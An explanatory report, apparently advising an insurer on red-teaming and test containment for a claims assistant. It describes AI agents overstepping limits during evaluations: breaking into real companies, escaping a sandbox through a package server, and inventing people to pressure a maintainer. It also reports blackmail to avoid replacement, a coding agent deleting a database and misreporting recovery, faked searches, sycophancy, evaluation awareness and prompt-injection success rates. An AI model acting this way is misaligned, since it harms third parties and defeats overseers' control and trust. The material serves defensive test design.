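A realistic test environment can cause harm, and models can also notice that it is artificial and behave differently. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of real companies through internet connections that the testers had overlooked or failed to secure. In another test, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, agents tried to deceive real people. Harm is the more pressing problem for the insurer, because a staging copy that can reach a real bank account or customer's inbox could do damage on the first day of testing.

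The 2026 incidents happened during tests of models' capabilities, mostly in cyber security, not during pre-launch tests of ordinary applications. Testers told the agents to break into simulated systems, gave them general-purpose computers and switched off filters that normally block hacking. The claims assistant has two narrow tools and no instruction to attack anything, so it is much less likely to cause a similar incident. But the insurer could make the same mistakes as those testers when setting up its test environment.

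### A fictional company with a real web address

Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers, built an exercise in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a made-up company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the instructions gave the company's name and its addresses in a simulated network. Irregular had tried to pick a name that no real organisation used, but missed a little-known website. Internet access was also on by mistake, so a model that looked beyond the simulation could find the real site.

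On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations from Irregular's environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the hidden text it had to retrieve. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with break-ins:

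- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional one's name, and reached login details and several hundred rows of live data.
- In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
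- In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI, Meta and Google had used the same testing firm. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models mistook a real website for the simulated target, exploited it, and found credentials that let it operate the site. Meta said in a statement, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), that its model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta would not give more detail, according to WUWM (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the company's internal systems.

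Google's case dates from May, but the company confirmed it only in September, after a press report. Gemini guessed a password to get into a service run by a company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It got into two other companies with credentials from public repositories. Google says Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

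Irregular says the problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, although The Record notes that it gave no total number of incidents. Anthropic found six cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At a rate of one in 10,000, 100 rehearsal runs would have had about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine would have revealed the open connection within a minute. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

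### AISI's open internet connection

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AISI describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out. According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it did not explain what they could do on the open internet.

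In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. So Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, a far higher rate than Irregular reported. The two rates come from different tasks, so the open connection cannot explain the whole difference.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the runs caused harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

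Some prompts were faulty and led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the test itself for the first three days. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

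### The route through OpenAI's package server

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, started in an environment where OpenAI meant agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents could install software from an internal server, Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, they left notes for one another on this server and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

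They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber security test, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents began exploiting another flaw the next day.

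Hard tasks again played a part. The exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the attack. Some agents already had the answer they needed but continued because they had concluded from the exercise's public code that the scoring program would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

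The test setup also left out instructions that customers' agents normally receive. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the system prompt and software from its coding product could reduce the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. If further experiments confirm this result, the insurer has another reason to test with the real system prompt.

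### Containing the insurer's tests

If the insurer uses a second LLM to attack its assistant, the attacking model will resemble the agents in these incidents more than the assistant does, because it has a difficult goal and its operators may have picked a model with fewer safeguards. The insurer should therefore limit the attacker to the staging chat window and the invoice upload, with no general web access. The attacker's instructions should also let it stop without succeeding, because "no route found" is a useful result if the refund tool's code makes a £5,000 refund impossible.

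*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. It advises using AI systems as red-teamers only where their out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

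National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance does not count an action caused by prompt injection as a "control incident", because somebody instructed the agent to take it. Most accidents in the insurer's staging environment would start with an injection written by its testers, so they would fall outside the definition, although the same controls would still contain them.

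Five measures from the incidents suit a much simpler application.

| Measure | In the claims assistant's staging environment | Check before the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound network rules | Staging can contact only the model's provider and a website that the insurer owns | Try to open other websites from every staging machine; every attempt should fail |
| Credentials that work only in staging | Each component has its own login, and live systems refuse all of them | Try each login on the live claims database and payments system |
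| Stubs for irreversible actions | Dummies replace the bank transfer and all outgoing email and letters | Request a £10 refund and confirm that it appears only in the dummy's log |
| Explicit scope | A list states which accounts, addresses and systems testers may attack | Search for the name and web address of every invented company, and repeat the search before each round |
| A stop procedure | Someone on duty can disconnect staging and shut down an automated attacker | Stop a harmless test and time how long it takes |

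An approved destination can be a way out. OpenAI's agents got out through Artifactory, and the EchoLeak attack on Copilot used an approved Teams service. The insurer should find out what the service at each address on its list can contact on staging's behalf. Shared logins are also risky. Many of OpenAI's workloads used the same Artifactory credential, which agents turned into administrator access by exploiting a flaw in the server.

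A written scope prevents misunderstandings with an outside testing firm, but it cannot contain a model. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then cited reaching the solution as a reason to continue. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

The stop procedure needs a rule for doubtful cases, because the responders on 27 June saw the alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The insurer could adopt a stricter rule, since pausing its staging environment would cause little disruption. If staging contacted an unlisted address, or a live system received a staging login, testing would stop until someone explained why. Before restarting, the team should check that the logs,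 network rules and shutdown mechanism still work, as the American guidance recommends.

### Replit's deleted database

A coding agent caused a simpler accident in July 2025, during ordinary use with no red team involved. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent. He reported that it had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent had permission to alter production data while doing development work, so Lemkin's instruction was the only protection. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

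The insurer could recreate these conditions by copying the live settings file into staging to save time. Its staging assistant would then look up real claims and send refund requests to the real payments system. To prevent this, the live systems should reject any connection from staging, whatever login it uses.

Lemkin also said the agent had wrongly told him he could not restore the data. The insurer should practise restoring its database from a backup before it runs tests in production, so its staff know what they can recover.

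### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A sealed environment full of dummy components and invented customers gives a model more clues that it is in a test. Researchers look for this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking the model directly, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, or examining its activations.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. They scored each model by the chance that it gave a randomly chosen test item a higher probability than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. These results show that a model can tell the difference when asked,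 but a model handling a refund may never consider whether it is being tested.

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, without evaluators having to ask. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found so many such remarks from an early version that it doubted it could learn much about the model from its tests without substantial further work. These counts can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

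### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model can recognise a realistic environment as a test and behave differently as a result. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 55.1 per cent of runs in which its reasoning described the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it described the situation as a test. The researchers did not control which runs fell into which group, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap. Schoen and colleagues addressed this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by altering what models reasoned about being tested. Models secretly broke rules less often when made more aware of being tested, and more often when made less aware.

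In these studies, models behaved better when they recognised a test, so the tests made them look safer than they were. In the 2026 incidents, some models did more harm because they mistook real systems for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the system date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. The research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also concluded that its target was real in all four of its runs, but carried on. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, and AISI says the evidence about what its own agents understood is mixed.

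The effect of recognising a test may depend on what the testers appear to want, which would explain both patterns. A model in a blackmail scenario may infer that the testers want to see restraint, while a model in a hacking contest has instructions to attack. Nobody has tested this explanation on the incidents, but it suggests that the insurer should not tell its assistant that a conversation is a simulation. If it did, the assistant might pay an undue refund in staging because it treats the money as imaginary, or refuse one because the request looks like a trap.

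### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by building tests from real usage. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), its researchers took past ChatGPT conversations and removed identifying details and the model's last reply. They then had a new model write that reply and checked it for misbehaviour. Models recognised these conversations as tests much less often than they recognised purpose-built scenarios.

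The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched. Nobody had designed a test for this fault.

Before its first launch, the insurer has no conversations with its assistant to replay, but it has chats between customers and claims handlers and may have some from trial users. Staff could rewrite these around invented customers to reduce the data protection problem, while keeping the spelling mistakes, missing details and impatience. Real chats contain few attacks, so testers would insert one at a natural point, such as a forged invoice after six ordinary messages about a windscreen.

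Replaying a recorded conversation works best one reply at a time. If the assistant asks for a policy number where the human handler asked for a photograph, the customer's next recorded message no longer makes sense. The lookup tool also has to return a record that fits the conversation. If the customer writes about a windscreen and the tool returns a record about a burst pipe, the mismatch is an obvious clue that the conversation is a test.

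### How much this matters for a claims assistant

The evidence for customer service is thin. Needham and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise a test, and the studies that measured behaviour looked at blackmail and secret rule-breaking. None of them measured whether an assistant that notices a test pays fewer refunds to customers who aren't owed them.

Many of the insurer's risks do not depend on whether the model recognises a test. The refund tool's code applies the £200 limit the same way in staging and production, and a search index that mixes up customers' files will do so in both. Evaluation awareness could affect results that depend on the model's choices, such as whether it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice or gives in to a customer who claims to be desperate.

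The insurer can easily measure the effect on its own assistant. Testers prepare 200 attacks in two versions. The first has customers called "Test User 7", round sums and a system prompt that mentions staging. The second has plausible names, untidy claims and the prompt intended for launch. If 12 attacks succeed in the first version and 30 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Something about the artificial version is making the assistant look safer, and the insurer should rely on the realistic figure. Similar results in both versions would suggest that those clues don't affect the assistant's behaviour, although it might have recognised both as tests.

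Some precautions against accidental harm make a test easier to recognise. Web addresses ending in ".test" can never belong to a real company, so using them would have prevented the mix-up at Irregular, but they also show that the environment is a test. The insurer could instead buy an ordinary-looking address for its invented garage. The peacock accident that helps testers trace leaks also reveals the test, so it should appear only in a few planted records.

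## How much of what could go wrong does an exercise cover?

A testing firm that reports 95 per cent coverage has tested 95 per cent of a list that somebody wrote. If the insurer's launch team lists ten harms and the testers attempt all ten, coverage is 100 per cent, even if an eleventh, unlisted harm would have done the most damage. It is much harder to find out what the list leaves out, or whether the attacks were any good, than to count how many of the listed harms the testers tried.

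### A grid for the claims assistant

To count combinations, the team can describe each attack by five features.

| Feature | Number of values | Values for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 | Undue refund, another customer's record, leaked system prompt, invented cover, valid claim turned away, unfair treatment, abusive reply, unsafe advice, hostile code in a browser, runaway costs |
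| Technique | 8 | Plain request, false claim of authority, invented emergency, role-play, encoded text, fake system message, fake reasoning, instruction disguised as routine procedure |
| Entry point | 5 | Chat message, claim form, repair invoice, witness statement, photograph |
| Language | 4 | English, Welsh, Polish, Punjabi |
| User role | 3 | Current customer, former customer, other driver in an accident |

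The grid has 10 × 8 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 combinations. Because a model's output varies, the team wants to run each one five times, or 24,000 runs in total. At three minutes a run, a person would need 1,200 hours. Many of the tests in the Singapore pilot took 50 to 100 hours. A program could send the attacks much faster, but someone would still have to check that each attack suited its combination and that the program had scored the result correctly.

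The team can delete combinations that make no sense, such as a former customer using a claim form that only current customers can open. But the grid grows quickly. Adding Urdu would create another 1,200 combinations.

### Testing every pair of values

Software testers often reduce a grid like this with pairwise testing, choosing a small set of tests in which every value of each feature appears at least once with every value of every other feature. The insurer's grid contains 343 such pairs of values, and each test covers ten of them.

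The set needs at least 80 tests, because there are 80 pairs of harm and technique and each test can include only one pair. For this grid, 80 are enough if the team arranges the other values carefully. Running each test five times takes 400 runs instead of 24,000.

Pairwise testing works well for faults that depend on one or two conditions. If the input filter misses encoded text in Polish, at least one of the 80 tests will combine those two values.

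The 80 tests are much weaker when a fault depends on three features. Suppose the assistant pays an undue refund when an invoice contains a false claim that a handler approved the refund, but not when a customer makes the same claim in the chat window. Only one of the 80 tests combines an undue refund with a false claim of authority, and it uses only one of the five entry points, so the chance that it uses the invoice is one in five. To cover every combination of harm, technique and entry point, the team would need at least 400 tests. If a fault depends on all five features, 80 tests have a one in 60 chance of including the right combination.

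The team can test some harms more thoroughly than others. It could run the 80 pairwise tests and add every combination for the two harms it fears most, undue refunds and disclosure of another customer's record. That makes 1,024 different tests, or 5,120 runs, about a fifth of the full grid.

### Conversations

Each combination in the grid describes a single attack, but a customer can build up to a request over many messages. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate threat, in which a series of exchanges gradually distorts the model's responses. A customer might spend ten messages saying that a handler called Mark has been helping her, then ask for the refund she says he promised.

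Adding multi-message conversations to the grid would make it unmanageable. If an attacker could use any of the eight techniques in each of three messages, the eight techniques would become 512 sequences, and the grid would have 307,200 combinations. It makes more sense to give testers a goal and a limit of, say, 30 messages, and let them decide how to pursue the goal. The team can then report how many goals the testers pursued and for how long, separately from its coverage of the grid.

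Testers often neglect conversations of more than one exchange. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of red-teaming prompts, and 19 of them worked only on single exchanges.

### Where the list comes from

Most teams start from a published list. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving a model more power than its job requires) and unbounded consumption, which covers runaway costs. OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, which plan and act with some independence, adds problems such as tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and poisoned memory. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, groups attackers' techniques by purpose, from reconnaissance to damage.

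These lists are a good check that the team hasn't forgotten a well-known problem. But a top ten leaves things out by design, and OWASP's mixes techniques, such as prompt injection, with harms, such as disclosure of sensitive information. A team that ran one test for each of the ten items could test both of these without ever trying to obtain a customer's record through an injection. The insurer should sort the items into the features of its grid before counting anything. ATLAS is more useful for techniques than for harms.

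Zhang and colleagues give more detail, with 14 categories of threat and several routes for each. One category, cross-context disclosure, includes a fault that the insurer might easily miss. An application may store answers and reuse them to save time and money. If the insurer's code labels a stored answer with the question but not the customer, Daniel could receive the answer prepared for Priya without any attack, just by asking "What is happening with my claim?"

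The 14 categories exclude weaknesses from ordinary software engineering, so they might not cover the flaw in Lenovo's chatbot that could let code run in a support agent's browser. OWASP covers that flaw under improper output handling. None of these lists has a category for treating some customers unfairly. The insurer's complaint records and claims handlers are better sources for harms like that.

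The insurer can roughly estimate how many harms its list omits. Suppose the claims handlers and the security testers write separate lists. The handlers think of eight harms and the testers of six, with four in common, so together they have ten. The testers thought of half the harms on the handlers' list. If their six harms are also half of all the possible ones, the total is 12 and two are missing from both lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because colleagues in the same company tend to think of the same things.

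### The same model under different attacks

A team can test every row of its grid using only attacks that no longer work on any system. Tests by the US government's CAISI show how misleading the results can be.

AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich, gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack messages and banking, and plants hostile instructions in the data it reads. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported that the strongest baseline attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three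 settings, which they were not designed for.

AgentDojo also left out some serious harms. CAISI added tasks in which the attacker tried to make the agent run a malicious program, send out a user's files in bulk or email personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was meeting, and the agent often complied.

Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five of the malicious tasks, from 57 per cent with a single attempt to 80 per cent when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. A garage that sends the insurer 25 invoices a month gets 25 attempts, so the single-attempt rate would understate the risk. Success rates also differed greatly between tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so the insurer should report each harm separately instead of averaging them.

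*The Attacker Moves Second* extends the comparison to 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. One method was an automated search in which a language model kept revising its most promising injections, for up to 800 attempts.

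The table gives some of the results on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the suite.

| Defence | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks the untrusted text) | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% |
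| PIGuard (a filter that looks for injections) | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% |

The fixed attack failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A team that used only this attack would have concluded that the model was safe, and could not have told whether any defence helped. The search also needed few attempts when it succeeded, with a median of 13 for Gemini without a defence.

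The MELON tests also provide some evidence on whether inside knowledge helps an attacker, which the companies' accounts of their government testers lacked. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the search got past MELON 76 per cent of the time without details of how it worked. When the researchers gave the attacking model full details of the defence, the rate rose to 95 per cent. The attacker was a program rather than a person, but the result supports showing the insurer's testers how its safeguards work.

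These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, so the figures don't predict how often an attack would work on a current product. Fixed attacks are still a quick way to check whether a change to the application has reopened an old weakness.

### People, programs and crowds

*The Attacker Moves Second* also compares people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. But the search ran only once on each scenario, while up to several hundred people attempted it. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

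The insurer will hire a few testers, not 500, so the comparison with individuals is more useful to it. That comparison suggests a good program can do as well as many individual testers at finding a wording that works, although three people are too small a sample to show how many. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy in what the search produced. They also found that automated attackers sometimes exploited the scoring instead of the application. One learned to repeat a phrase many times because that raised its score. People should therefore check the successes a program reports.

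Some programs also learn from partial progress, as Google's did when it attacked Gemini. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measured how far an agent went along the sequence of tool calls that an attacker wanted, and used this to guide the next attack. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their method succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for the strongest earlier automated method. An injection that made the claims assistant look up Priya's record without sending it anywhere would count as partial progress. The program needs access to the tool log, and someone has to write out the harmful sequence beforehand, so it can't discover a harm that nobody has described.

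Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that manual testing is slow and expensive, and that human testers can be inconsistent and overlook some kinds of attack. All three work for Infosys, a technology services company. They describe ASTRAL, a tool that generates new test prompts to meet coverage targets and found many more unsafe responses than fixed test sets did. They also report that JailBench, a set of Chinese prompts, exposed weaknesses that English-centred sets had missed. This is a good reason to keep languages in the grid and to have people who speak them write the attacks.

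Large competitions are the best evidence of what a crowd of testers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one, the *AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge*, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 of these attempts, about 3 per cent, succeeded. When the organisers reused a selection of the attacks, a single attempt broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of the test behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours. These rates are much higher than 3 per cent because the reused attacks were already known to work, while the competition figure also counts beginners' clumsy attempts.

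The success rate also depended on the entry point. Attempts to obtain confidential information succeeded 7.8 per cent of the time when participants typed the attack themselves and 29.8 per cent of the time when they hid it in other content. Testers who used only the insurer's chat window could therefore test for every harm without trying the route by which attacks succeed more often.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on hidden instructions. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff of several companies whose models were tested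 helped write the paper.

Only 0.5 per cent of attacks on Opus succeeded, but participants still found at least one that worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the main results. An insurer who looked only at the success rate would miss this. Successes also kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so there was little sign that the crowd was running out of attacks.

The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so the competition did not measure what an attacker could achieve by responding to the agent's replies.

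CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because models increasingly resist known, fixed attacks. The company Gray Swan organised the competition in the paper and has repeated it several times. The latest round was in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The insurer could not easily put its own assistant in such a competition before launch, but it could choose its model partly on the results and use any published attacks as a starting point.

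### Counting attacks that are nearly the same

A testing firm may report that it tried 10,000 attacks, but that number is a poor measure of coverage if most of the attacks are near-copies of each other. Several people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. They wanted to cover as many kinds of prompt as possible, and prompts that differ by only a few words add almost nothing.

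Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, then looked for near-copies among the successful attacks. They converted each attack into a set of numbers representing its meaning and linked attacks whose numbers were very similar. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all of which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a special control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63, and three of the next four groups each came from a single person.

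That result is a good reason to hire testers with different backgrounds. If one person in 464 can find an attack that works in half the scenarios, a team of three may well have no one who would think of it.

The researchers also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The insurer could use these instead of its eight techniques, but its grid would grow to 16,200 combinations and the smallest pairwise set to 270 tests. The strategies that worked best against agents using ordinary tools were mostly different from those that worked best against coding agents or agents that controlled a computer screen. A short list of strategies copied from a test of coding assistants might therefore be a poor fit for a claims assistant.

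Coverage also depends on which model the attacks were developed on. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. If the insurer's assistant runs on a strong model and the testers bring attacks they developed on a weak one, a perfect score will mostly reflect the weakness of the attacks.

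### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's checks missed sycophancy in a new version of its model. The safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Results from other tests, of ability and general behaviour, looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because the model had become too eager to please. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it.

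The cause was also hard to find by checking one change at a time. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together.

More attacks would not have helped, because nobody was attacking the model. The insurer could have the same problem with a customer who wrongly believes her policy covers a cracked windscreen. If the assistant is too agreeable to correct her, she may pay for the repair and learn later that she isn't covered. A grid that listed only harms caused by dishonest people would omit this case.

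### Can testers find harms that nobody listed?

Critics of red-teaming argue that it can find only what its designers are worried about. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues make a version of this argument. Drawing on earlier research, they say that people usually imagine the threat as someone trying to break the system, which draws attention away from harm to ordinary users. They conclude that the people they interviewed tended to overlook the context of use, the kind of interaction and who the user is. A test plan focused on attackers could easily leave out a recently bereaved customer who sends short, confused messages about her husband's car.

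The interviews are limited evidence about companies that test their own products. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. All had a background in computer science, which may explain some of the blind spots.

The usual reply is that exploratory testing exists for this purpose, since exploratory testers have no script and follow up whatever seems odd. The Japanese exercise on a retrieval system gives this reply some support, because two of its seven findings came from procedures that the testers devised during the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o update supports it more strongly. Some of the experts who tried the update before its release said that its behaviour felt slightly off, which the formal tests had missed. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good and users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

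Exploratory testing can find problems outside the planned categories, but this only helps if somebody acts on findings that have no category or measurement. OpenAI now says it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

Some open-ended tests still limit which harms testers can find. In the competition on hidden instructions, participants could invent any attack, but the organisers had chosen the harmful action for every scenario, so participants could find new techniques but not new harms. A bounty that pays only for undue refunds would limit the insurer's testers in the same way.

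In a three-week exercise, the insurer could set aside three days for testers who have not seen the grid. These testers should include a claims handler, someone who has recently made a claim, and a security specialist. Their report form should have a space for anything that felt wrong, even if they can't say why, and a named manager should answer each of these notes in writing before launch. If a note reveals a new harm, the team adds it to the grid. An eleventh harm needs at least eight more pairwise tests, one for each technique.

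## What does it show when testers find nothing?

Finding nothing proves much less than finding a failure, because the next attempt might work. If a tester gets the claims assistant to pay a refund that isn't owed, and can do it again, the insurer knows that the version under test can lose it money, however many other attempts failed. The value of a clean result depends on how many attempts the testers made, how varied they were, and whether anyone would have noticed if one had worked.

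### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the assistant pays a refund it shouldn't in a fraction p of test runs. The chance that n independent runs all finish without a failure is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1 per cent, 500 runs have only a 39 per cent chance of including a failure.

After a clean test, the team can use the same formula to work out how high the failure rate could still be. By convention, they find the rate p that would have given only a 5 per cent chance of a clean result, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

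For large tests, p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still open at 95% confidence | Failures in 100,000 similar conversations |
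|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the assistant could still fail 100 times in 100,000 similar conversations. If the insurer paid out £200 for each failure, it would lose £20,000.

The 95 per cent means that if the rate were 0.1 per cent or higher, at most one test in 20 would find nothing. This is not the same as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

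IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, it allows no failures. An application that passes with 50 prompts could still fail almost 6 per cent of the time. IMDA accepts that an application that passes may fail in unusual cases, and treats a pass as a sign that the developer has dealt with the known cases.

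### A miscalculation in the Starter Kit

A footnote in the Starter Kit wrongly says that detecting a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 per cent. A team would need about 30,000 prompts for 95 per cent confidence and about 92,000 for 99.99 per cent.

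The footnote cites the AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot, where the figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. He does not show how he calculated it. At a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average, but a failure would not be almost certain. If none of the 10,000 prompts produced a failure, the team could say with 99.99 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 0.09 per cent, nine times the figure in the footnote.

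Both documents use the figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correction strengthens that argument. But an insurer that relied on the footnote would believe it had almost certainly ruled out a failure rate that its test had a 37 per cent chance of missing. Most testers in the pilot used far fewer prompts, usually a few hundred.
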